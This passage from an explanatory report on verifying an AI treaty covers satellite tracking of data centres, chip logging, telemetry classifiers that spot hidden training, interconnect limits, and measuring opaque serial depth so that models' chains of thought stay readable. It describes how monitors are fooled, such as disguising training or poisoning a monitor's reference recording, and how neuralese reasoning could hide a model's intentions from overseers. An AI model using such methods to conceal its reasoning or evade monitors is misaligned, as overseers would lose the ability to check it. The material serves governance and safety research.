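Analysts can catch some of these errors by checking paperwork. In the United States, diesel generators and gas turbines normally need an air quality permit, and the application may list the capacity of each machine, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Companies also volunteer information, as the developer Crusoe did when it published the power capacity and number of chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at Abilene, which gave figures from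 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

Much of the method's accuracy therefore depends on local governments that publish documents and companies that have little wish to hide. A treaty verifier could not count on either, and for a secret military site would probably not find a permit like the one that confirmed the Omaha estimate.

### Checking what companies announce

Imagery can also reveal false statements about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with official records for two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the report is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method, but anyone can repeat its comparison of dates.

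The first site is in Ajman, where the Emirati company Khazna announced a data centre of 20 halls with 5 MW each. A Google Earth image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards there. On 15 October 2024 Khazna said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before is consistent with this. It shows a perimeter and a dark line across the soil, which a sharper image from November showed was the start of a road.

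On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, but images taken after the claim are better evidence. Those from May, June and August show work still under way, and in August the foundation at the eastern end was still bare. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company's start date also moved, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

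At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, an aerial photograph from 31 March 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15 temporary ones. The photograph was taken from a specially commissioned aeroplane, but the Federation of American Scientists says a satellite image could have served the same purpose. After complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and in July it won approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from 19 October 2025 shows 12 turbines.

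The same image shows three substations at Colossus. The local utility had already published the planned capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third looked about as big as the larger one, so the author guessed 150 MW, and the utility's account of xAI's supply supports that. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

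Satellite monitoring doesn't cost much by the standards of arms control. Recent high-resolution images sell for hundreds to several thousand dollars each. At $3,000 per image, photographing each of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database once a month would cost about $3.5 million a year.

New construction also gives a verifier time to react. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a large new building should be visible well before it is used for training. Moving chips into an existing building gives no such warning.

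### Half the world's AI compute, and much less of China's

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that the database covered 13 sites at its launch in November 2025, all in the United States, with about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. A year later Epoch AI put its coverage at 45% of deployed capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The missing capacity need not be secret, because the analysts leave out sites that opened before 2024, with some exceptions, and know that many sites under 100 MW are missing.

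Most of the AI data centres found in satellite images are in the United States. Texas has 14, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. The largest by IT power is Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic and has a capacity of 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis is second, at 946 MW. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia, at 473 MW, is the only one of the top five outside the United States.

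In September 2026, three of the 86 sites in the database (3.5%) were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that displays the data, warns that this reflects what open sources can verify, not where companies are building. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%.

Two of the Chinese sites, both in Inner Mongolia, hold an estimated 204,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a tenth of the roughly 2 million that China probably had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the share is lower now if the total has grown. Tao gives an official Chinese figure for mid-2025 and a projection by the market research firm IDC of 1,037 exaflops for the end of the year. The projection equals roughly a million H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, half of Epoch AI's estimate. Satellite images of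 a few campuses cannot show which total is right. The official series may leave out smuggled chips, or it may count different machines.

The larger of the two is Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* entry, with 123,000 H100-equivalents and chips that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses. The other campus belongs to Huawei. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* traces it from the first land clearing in October 2023 to August 2026, and shows how much analysts can learn from images of a roof. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears. The analysts concluded from smears on some fans and the finished building that Building 1 was running by June 2025. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above some of its towers but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, Building 4 had smeared fans and cars parked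 in front, so they counted it as operational.

Epoch AI used three kinds of equipment to estimate the size of the Horinger site, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the study. It estimated 286 MW for four buildings, three of them running, and compared this with 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators. The figures are roughly similar, though the highest is a third above the lowest.

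Foreign observers have also watched a much larger campus being built in the same region. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* describes satellite images from an Al Jazeera investigation that show farmland and a small village near Ulanqab in July 2025 and huge buildings about 15 months later. The images show how fast the Chinese group Envision built the campus, but the claim that it will hold up to a million AI processors when finished comes from the company.

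### What the roof does not reveal

The analysts saw no chips at Horinger, so they inferred the type from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the 910B. The assumed chip type greatly affects the estimate of computing power. Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or about 480 per megawatt, while Colossus 2 has about 1,180 per megawatt. The 191 MW building in Omaha would hold 91,000 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and 225,000 at the second, though the towers outside would be the same in either case.

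Using sales records to identify chips also makes it harder for a verifier to check the registry against the buildings. If the verifier uses the registry to decide which chips are inside a building, any error in the registry will carry over into the estimate for that building, and the two will seem to agree. Epoch AI faces a similar risk because some of its figures on who owns which chips come from its study of data centres. It therefore uses only the figures that don't depend on that study.

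Satellite images also can't show whether the racks are full. For Horinger, Epoch AI relies on a report that companies occupy about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of the estimated 81,000. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that an image taken before the roof goes on may show where the rows of racks will stand. This would give an upper limit on the number of racks, but not a count of the chips installed later.

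Shared buildings are even harder to assess from satellite images. xAI rents only part of a building in Atlanta, so nobody could work out its share from the cooling units on the outside. The entry for its cluster there, which Globaia reproduces, lists 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s, but those numbers come from documents that Business Insider obtained.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell an AI data centre from any other kind. Satellites may sometimes help, since two zones at Horinger have the dense cooling typical of AI chips and a third does not. But dense cooling shows only that a lot of power goes into a small space, and it would look the same whether the chips were training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather.

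### Heat and electricity

Infrared images might help show whether a site is running. Chips in constant use give off heat day and night, and Scher and Thiergart expect an active data centre to stay within a narrow temperature range while its surroundings warm and cool. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful and think infrared could reveal large sites hidden from ordinary cameras, because so much heat is difficult to mask.

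There is little public evidence on how well thermal images from satellites can monitor AI data centres. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to decide whether a site is operating, but a drone needs access to the airspace. The sharpest commercial thermal-imaging satellite is HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026. It can resolve details of 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that is fine enough to pick out warm roofs, chillers and substations, but leaves testing this to future work. Wasil and colleagues concede that a determined state could put a data centre underground or disguise where its heat goes. Intelligence agencies have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, but how well those would work on a data centre is not public.

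Electricity records can show how hard a site is working, which satellite images cannot. Epoch AI says that the data centres in its database typically average 60–80% of their capacity. If a 100 MW site drew only 10 MW all month, most of its chips were idle or absent. Wasil and colleagues think a verifier could use a good energy reading to estimate the number of FLOP performed, which could then be compared with a cap. Without more precise methods, they expect this to expose only large violations.

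The records are also hard to get, because a utility has to hand them over or a spy has to steal them. They may be incomplete too, since sites with their own gas turbines may take only part of their power from the grid. A steady load is also weak evidence on its own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and most of those would have nothing to do with a violation. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run around the clock, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites.

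### Proving that there are no others

Everything so far concerns sites that were already known. A treaty partner also wants to know that there are no others. Epoch AI's method is less useful for this because it starts from news, permits and announcements, which a secret site would not generate. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical imagery poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, and warns that even some very large ones may look too generic to recognise.

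Ben Cottier, who works on the database, is more confident about large sites. In Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025), he says that it is "hard to hide the massive chillers" they need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The study was small, and nobody was trying to conceal the buildings.

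The drop occurs because small data centres use ordinary cooling equipment. The descriptions below come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column is calculated from the H100's top speed and the draft treaty's ceiling.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What shows from above | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, odd for a building of 2,000 square metres | 28 hours |
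| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hotels and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 4 months |

Satellites stop detecting data centres reliably at some size between 10,000 and 1,000 chips, and even 1,000 chips could soon exceed the compute limit. With a much higher limit, such as the 10^27 FLOP in some other proposals, 1,000 chips would take more than 30 years to reach it, so satellites could detect far more of the ways to cheat.

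Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they admit that they have not studied concealment in depth and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Baker and colleagues see satellite and aerial images as most helpful alongside inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors can use the images to locate a site, but they still need the inspected party to let them in.

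Counting chips gives the only firm limit on what could be hidden. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million with no known owner. A data centre containing all of those chips would be roughly as powerful as Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre by compute.

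## Does knowing where the chips are show what they compute?

Suppose a verifier traced that last million chips as well. A complete list would show how much computation the owners could carry out, but not how much they did carry out, or what for. The link between the two is a multiplication:

**total FLOP = chips × top speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 40% utilisation is commonly assumed for large training runs. At that rate, 100,000 H100s pass the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and reach 10^25 in about three days. Sixteen H100s, the most that the treaty would allow outside a monitored facility, perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

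This calculation is almost all an inspector needs for the sixteen chips, because they would take years to reach the ceiling. But an inspector can learn very little from it about how the 100,000 chips are used. Those chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, which their owner could use for one forbidden run far above the ceiling, more than a thousand approved runs just under it, or answering customers' questions.

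### A log on every chip

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a 2022 language model, Shavit (2023) proposed a three-part design for closing this gap. Later researchers still use the design as a starting point.

The first is on the chip, where firmware (built-in control software) pauses the work at random moments and copies whatever model weights are in memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip stores only a hash, a short fingerprint that practically no other data would produce. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

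A fingerprint alone doesn't show how the weights were trained, so the owner must also record each training run's settings, its data in the order the model saw them, and intermediate versions of the weights. If this record is genuine, repeating the training should produce the weights that the chip fingerprinted. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier repeats only a few stretches between saved versions, allowing for small differences caused by hardware noise. The verifier does this on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the owner's data and weights never leave it.

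The third part is a chip registry, much like the one described earlier, from which the verifier picks chips to inspect. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, if each chip saved its weights about once every ten days. The figures assume H100s running at full speed. The row for 10^24 applies Shavit's formula to the draft treaty's ceiling.

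| Size of run to catch (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10^24 | 7,600 | 760,000 |
| 10^25 | 770 | 77,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,000 |

Bigger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips, or the same chips for longer, so a random inspection is more likely to land on one of them. Shavit estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP across 10 million chips would take about 760 inspectors, nearly three times as many as the IAEA had in 2021. The world already has about 20 million AI chips. Weights saved before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation, so the guarantee in the table applies to runs that reach twice the limit. A verifier could compensate by halving the threshold and doubling the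 inspections.

Nobody has built the whole system. Shavit left the second part as an open problem because an owner might invent a false record that leads to the right weights, and researchers had already fooled earlier schemes of this kind. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed tests for such forgeries as an unsolved challenge. There has been some progress on the first part. Companies including Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced Confidential Computing, a set of chip features that let two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can otherwise see. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions.

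Shavit also saw no easy way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or, say, modelling the climate, and would have exempted some chips from logging until someone found a way to do so. Researchers have since done the most experiments on this problem.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Training a model on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy as having the model read it. To answer a question, a model only passes text forward through its layers, which engineers call inference. In training, the chip follows each forward pass with a backward pass, which calculates how every weight should change and takes about twice as much computation. The chip then updates the weights, and these updates leave a recognisable pattern in its power draw.

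In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to distinguish training from other work using nine readings that chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, and their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then disguised training and retrained the classifier on the disguises. In the last round, using full knowledge of how the classifier worked, they evaded it up to 94% of the time. A retrained version caught between 43% and 87% of similar disguises it had never seen. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, with detection above 99%, though they never used more than eight chips at once.

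All of these results assume that nobody has falsified the readings. An owner who controls the software can make a chip report almost anything, so Rahman and Tajdari's method needs chips that prevent tampering. The verifier must then rely again on the hardware features that Baker and colleagues distrust.

A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe on a single Nvidia H200 to make 930 five-second recordings of seventeen language models and twenty-five other kinds of work. Their classifier identified the right category 97% of the time, even for models that were not in its training data. They then tested four ways of disguising the work, and the classifier detected at least 99% of the training hidden by three of them. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on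 GPUs for AI Governance*, instead used delays in timing and memory access, which give some indication of how busy the chip is when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer it sits in.

A classifier of this kind can detect only the disguises that somebody thought of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead has the verifier record a chip's current while the chip does the work its owner has declared, and later flag anything that looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. Although the monitor had been given no examples of training, it caught, typically in three seconds, all 188 training episodes hidden among declared inference, including some only five seconds long.

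The weak point is the reference recording. If the verifier leaves out a type of permitted work, the monitor usually raises the alarm almost constantly, which is annoying but obvious. If the owner trains while the verifier is recording, the monitor can learn to accept hidden training and raise no alarm. In one test, training that made up only about 5% of part of the recording was enough to cause this. Kimpson concludes that a verifier has to witness the recording and keep testing the monitor with known examples of training, because a monitor that raises no alarm may not be working.

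Monitoring many chips could produce many false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours, during which the chip was idle for all but half an hour. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of work that was not training, which would be about 3,000 chips at any moment in a data centre of that size. A verifier could react only when thousands of chips raised alarms together, as they should during a large training run, but nobody has tested this. Kimpson's experiments used a model with 168 million weights on a single chip, and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

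Even a perfect classifier could not verify the FLOP cap, because the treaty permits small training runs and a chip in a small run may look much the same as a chip in a giant one. The classifier is better suited to a simpler rule, such as a promise that a particular data centre will do no training. It is even less useful for the ban on opaque recurrence, because a model that reasons in neuralese for paying customers is doing inference. Sensors may still help verify architecture, though. Rahman and Tajdari cite 2022 work by Maia and colleagues, who inferred the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable.

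### Limiting the links between servers

A verifier could try to make training impractical instead of watching for it. In a large training run, many copies of the model work on different data at the same time, and after every step they have to exchange gradients, the changes each copy has computed for the weights. Copies used for inference, such as answering customers' questions, have nothing to exchange with each other. A cap on the interconnect, the high-speed links that let many chips work as one computer, should therefore slow training severely without affecting inference.

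*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how the data traffic from training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, compares with the output from running it. One full set of gradients is about 1.3 terabytes, so if a training step takes ten seconds, each copy of the model has to send and receive more than 250 gigabytes per second in total. A group of 72 chips running the finished model produces at most about 720,000 tokens per second, or 1.4 megabytes per second at two bytes per token. The training figure is more than 100,000 times larger.

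They tested the idea in July 2026 in a project supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI. They used two servers, each with two A100s (the generation before the H100), joined by an ordinary network cable. Training an 8-billion-weight model and a smaller one of a different design sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Answering questions in text sent about 10 kilobytes per second. They chose a limit of 1 megabyte per second.

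Among legitimate workloads, image generation came closest to exceeding the limit, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second, so a busier image service might need a higher limit. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the current limit, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts or having the verifier check the weights on a separate server first.

They acknowledge that the prototype is "trivially spoofable" because it is software running on the owner's machines. A real limit would have to be built into hardware that the owner cannot alter, and they report that the engineering company Amodo Design has prototyped one on separate network processors.

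A harder problem is that the method relies on training and inference staying different. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to make models reason. In this process, the model writes many answers and learns from the best. Most of that work is inference, and relatively little is conventional training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether an interconnect limit would stop it. They also point out that the limit cannot be used to distinguish inference with one model from inference with another, so it would not help enforce a rule about architecture.

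### Accounting for every hour

A network tap, which copies the data passing between servers, can help a verifier check whether a server is running the declared model. The verifier could sample the questions sent to the server and the answers it returned, run the declared model on the same questions elsewhere, and compare the answers. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the companies Amodo Design and Ulyssean have built prototypes. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware beside the chips, and that taps further away would miss some of the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, the owner also has to hand over a key.

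Even if a verifier confirms that the declared work took place, the chips may also have done undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose accounting for chip time the way an auditor accounts for money. The verifier uses sensors to estimate how much work the chips did, estimates how much the declared jobs should have needed, and checks that the two roughly agree. Warning signs include jobs that seem oddly slow and chips that draw more power than their declared work requires.

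In a large cluster, even a good audit can miss enough computing to exceed a low limit. A cluster of 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can account for 95% of them, the other 3.6 million are enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or five times the treaty's limit. To rule out even one run at the limit each month, the verifier would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours.

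A developer can hide computation by understating its utilisation. Suppose it declares a run at 30% utilisation but achieves 40%. The run finishes in three-quarters of the declared time, leaving the remaining quarter free for other work. To catch this, the verifier has to know how fast the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem. Kimpson, summarising related work with Baker and Graham, reports that power readings put a much tighter limit on hidden computation once the verifier can rerun the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues still expect methods based on outside devices to suit agreements in which a small undeclared fraction does no great harm.

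### Training spread over many sites

Everything so far applies to clusters their owners have declared. The main threat is distributed training on undeclared chips, at sites too small to attract attention.

For a long time, slow connections made it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the copies of the model had to exchange gradients after every step. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes most of that traffic. Each site trains its own copy for perhaps a hundred steps. The sites then combine what they have learned, update their copies and go back to training separately. Newer versions may need even less communication.

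Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo against their own limit, with the two servers synchronising every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Ordinary training had produced a constant stream, but DiLoCo produced occasional bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, with no traffic between them. The monitor still detected the bursts because they were far above the 1-megabyte threshold.

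The same limit was less effective as a physical barrier. At 1 megabyte per second, sending 10 terabytes would take nearly four months, for a job that originally took an hour or two, but sending the 100 gigabytes would take only 28 hours. That is still a severe delay, but a method that synchronised less often or sent less data each time would shorten it.

Outside declared data centres there is no limiter, and the draft treaty only requires owners to register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over any network. The last condition already forbids unregistered distributed training, but the owner of a small site could deny to inspectors that it was part of a larger cluster. The bandwidth condition does not help much either, because 25 gigabits per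 second is about 3 gigabytes per second, and even ordinary training averaged no more than that in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, though the test used only four chips.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls this a sort of loophole. To find out how much it mattered, a member of the group built a simulator of training over the internet, which extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody had attempted. MIRI then changed the definition so that a cluster also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

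The change affects chips with a lot of memory for their speed. An A100 can have the same 80 gigabytes as an H100 but is only about a third as fast. An unregistered site could hold about 50 A100s under the old rule and can hold 16 under the new one. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the cheat to use five times as many sites. The cheat would then need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians visiting them might reveal the project. MIRI announced the change in April 2026, before releasing the full report, so outsiders could not yet check the assumptions behind these figures.

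A cheat with more modest aims would need far fewer sites. The next table applies the 40% utilisation from the start of this section to three possible limits. The last column ignores the time lost to slow connections, so the real numbers would be higher.

| Limit on a training run (FLOP) | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach it | Share of that cluster's year | Sites of 16 H100s needed to reach it in a year |
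|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 0.08% | 5 |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 0.8% | 50 |
| 10^27 | 9½ months | 79% | 5,000 |

### How much of the advantage is left

With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, compute keeps most of its verification advantage over architecture even when the verifier has to check how chips are used as well as where they are. A secret run would occupy most of a very large cluster for most of a year, so an audit would detect it even if it missed 5% of the chip-hours. To avoid using such a cluster, a developer would have to spread the run across thousands of hidden sites. The verifier can do much of the checking with chip counts, power readings and traffic volumes, without inspecting any model.

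In a large data centre, a limit of 10^24 FLOP is not much easier to verify than an architectural restriction. A forbidden run would use too small a share of the total compute to stand out in the accounts, so the verifier would have to learn what each job was from training records or from taps and reruns. Baker and colleagues' confidentiality measures might keep that information from leaking, but the owner would still have to submit the model's code and weights for checking. A record complete enough to repeat a training run also contains the model's architecture. The verifier of a compute limit therefore needs nearly the same access as the verifier of an architectural restriction, and the remaining difference is that FLOP are easier to define than a forbidden loop.

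## What would an architectural restriction forbid, and can it be defined precisely?

A forbidden design may be easier or harder to define depending on the rule's purpose. Some people want to keep models' reasoning readable, and others want to halt research into better designs. A proposal in one essay would require every large developer to use a design that can never become too capable.

### What people have proposed

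Much of the case against opaque recurrence comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They argue that today's models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so anyone who reads the chain of thought may notice bad intentions. A model with opaque recurrence would not have to write out its reasoning to solve those problems.

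One participant in the forum thread *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* wants AI companies to agree not to train neuralese models at all. An alternative is to test each finished model to see whether monitors still catch it misbehaving. By then the company has spent a lot of money on the model and wants to use it, so the participant expects any dispute about the tests to be biased towards release. Under a rule about the design, the company would know before training whether the model is allowed.

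The forum post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* adds that no company wants to be the only one with readable models if readability makes them less efficient. Its first suggestion is a joint voluntary commitment. Redwood Research asks only for disclosure, but its proposal also covers internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier.

A ban on research would go further. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, also has an article restricting research into AI algorithms and hardware that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Without such an article, better algorithms would gradually weaken the ceiling. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* cites the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which ban development as well as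 stockpiles, as precedents for a treaty of this kind. But it is much less clear which machine learning papers bring superintelligence closer than which work counts as developing those weapons, and Scher and colleagues have admitted that they don't yet have good answers about the article's details.

*Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance*, a late-2024 essay, proposes prescribing a design instead of banning one. Above some compute threshold, developers could use only a "tuned dead end", a technique that is good enough to make money but can't reach human-level intelligence unless its developers start again from scratch. The essay's guess is that limits on compute will stop working in 10 to 20 years, as small, cheap devices become powerful enough to run human-level AI. A limit built into the technique would still work then, and nobody could simply switch it off.

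Nobody has found such a technique. To attract companies, it would have to outperform deep learning up to some point and then stop improving. The author suggested testing language models made of decision trees, but expected them to perform very poorly, and a few months later added a note giving up hope that a more data-efficient method could fill this role. Enforcement would also be difficult, since someone could evade checks on AI chips by running a forbidden neural network on ordinary processors.

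Opaque recurrence has a much better developed definition than either of these.

### What passes through text

As *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* explains, an ordinary transformer can send results from its later layers back to its earlier ones only as tokens. Each layer can also read what it stored while processing earlier tokens, but this doesn't send anything back to lower layers. A model that writes a million tokens can therefore reason at length, but no unreadable stretch of that reasoning is longer than one pass through the layers.

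A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it picks a token. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who writes about model design, describes two public examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, equivalent to 44 layers, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, equivalent to 192. Looping saves memory because the model stores each layer's weights only once, but it takes about as much computation as a model with that many separate layers. The model still picks a token after the last pass. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that no hidden state builds up over the whole answer, so the unreadable computation before each token is longer but still limited.

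A latent-reasoning model removes that limit. Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, feeds the list of numbers from its last layer straight back into its first without picking a token. It repeats this as often as needed, then writes its answer as text. A newer design, the full-bandwidth transformer, passes hidden numbers along while also writing text. Its output would look like a normal chain of thought, but a reader wouldn't know how much of the reasoning had bypassed the text.

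Developers have a reason to want this, since an ordinary transformer discards almost all the information behind each token it chooses. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits, while the list of numbers behind it might have 16,384 entries of 16 bits each, nearly 16,000 times as much. But an ordinary transformer can train on all the tokens in a text at once, while a recurrent model has to finish each step before it starts the next. As of 2025, nobody had made a neuralese model work at scale, according to *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*. Even modest looping has drawbacks. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved the model only a little and made training slower and less stable.

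### Measuring the longest unreadable stretch

Engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer, which makes it hard to compare these designs by counting layers. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind instead break the whole calculation down into small operations with no more than two inputs each. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, with four pairs added in the first step, two in the second and one in the third. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up.

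Opaque serial depth is the number of steps on the longest path between two readable points. Since the same calculation can often be arranged in different ways, the definition uses the arrangement with the fewest steps. Nobody knows how to find that arrangement for a large model, so researchers find a good one and report its depth as an upper bound. The definition also limits the number of operations, because otherwise a table of every possible question and answer would give any model a low depth.

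Brown-Cohen et al. leave open what counts as readable. They suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at that point, or whether training made it resemble human writing. They expect both to involve judgement calls.

Redwood Research's version, which the group published in September 2026, tries to reduce the need for judgement. A revised paper followed in November, by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. In their version, tokens count as readable if they meet these conditions:

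- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, computer code or images.
- Developers have not added new outputs without a human meaning, such as invented tokens or raw lists of numbers.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it uses the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

Sheffield and colleagues add that training must not treat a token as an adjustable number. In ordinary training, small corrections pass backwards through the model, but they cannot pass through the choice of a token. If they could, they might gradually turn the tokens into a private code.

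For a standard transformer, Redwood gives this approximate formula:

**depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden dimension⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)**

The hidden dimension is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and the sequence length is the number of tokens the model can take into account. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from long sums. Each layer contains four sums over lists about as long as the hidden dimension and one over all the tokens in the sequence. The 17 covers the smaller operations, including a sum over the 128 numbers in a typical attention head.

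Suppose a model has 100 layers, a hidden dimension of 16,384 and a sequence length of about a million tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the hidden dimension and sequence length are 14 and about 20, so each layer has a depth of 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93. The table shows the result for the model as built, for a version that runs 60 of its 100 layers three times, and for a version that takes 1,000 Coconut-style latent steps.

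| Design | Layers passed between readable points | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 | 9,300 |
| Looped transformer | 40 + 3 × 60 = 220 | 20,460 |
| Latent reasoning | 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 | 9,300,000 |

The other inputs matter much less than the number of layers. Doubling the sequence length adds one step per layer, or about 1%, and doubling the hidden dimension adds about 4%.

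Among open models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the depth of ordinary transformers will grow by about 22% a year. At that rate, ordinary transformers would take about four years to match the looped model in the table and more than thirty to match the latent one.

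A legal limit of 100,000 would therefore leave today's open models plenty of room and still stop the latent model at its eleventh step. But it would also allow a developer to loop all 100 layers ten times. A limit of 20,000 would only just forbid the looped model in the table, and might also forbid an ordinary transformer within a few years.

The choice of unit also matters. *13 Arguments* uses a definition by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, which counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications. Roger set the limit at 100,000 such operations in a row without readable text, and *13 Arguments* lowers it to 10,000. The open model Qwen3-235B performs about 470 in one pass through its 94 layers, or five per layer. At that rate, the three designs in the table come to 500, 1,100 and 500,000. The ratios are the same as Redwood's, but a limit of 10,000 would allow about 20 full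 passes through the layers under this definition and barely one under Redwood's.

### Loops, caches and cheap arithmetic

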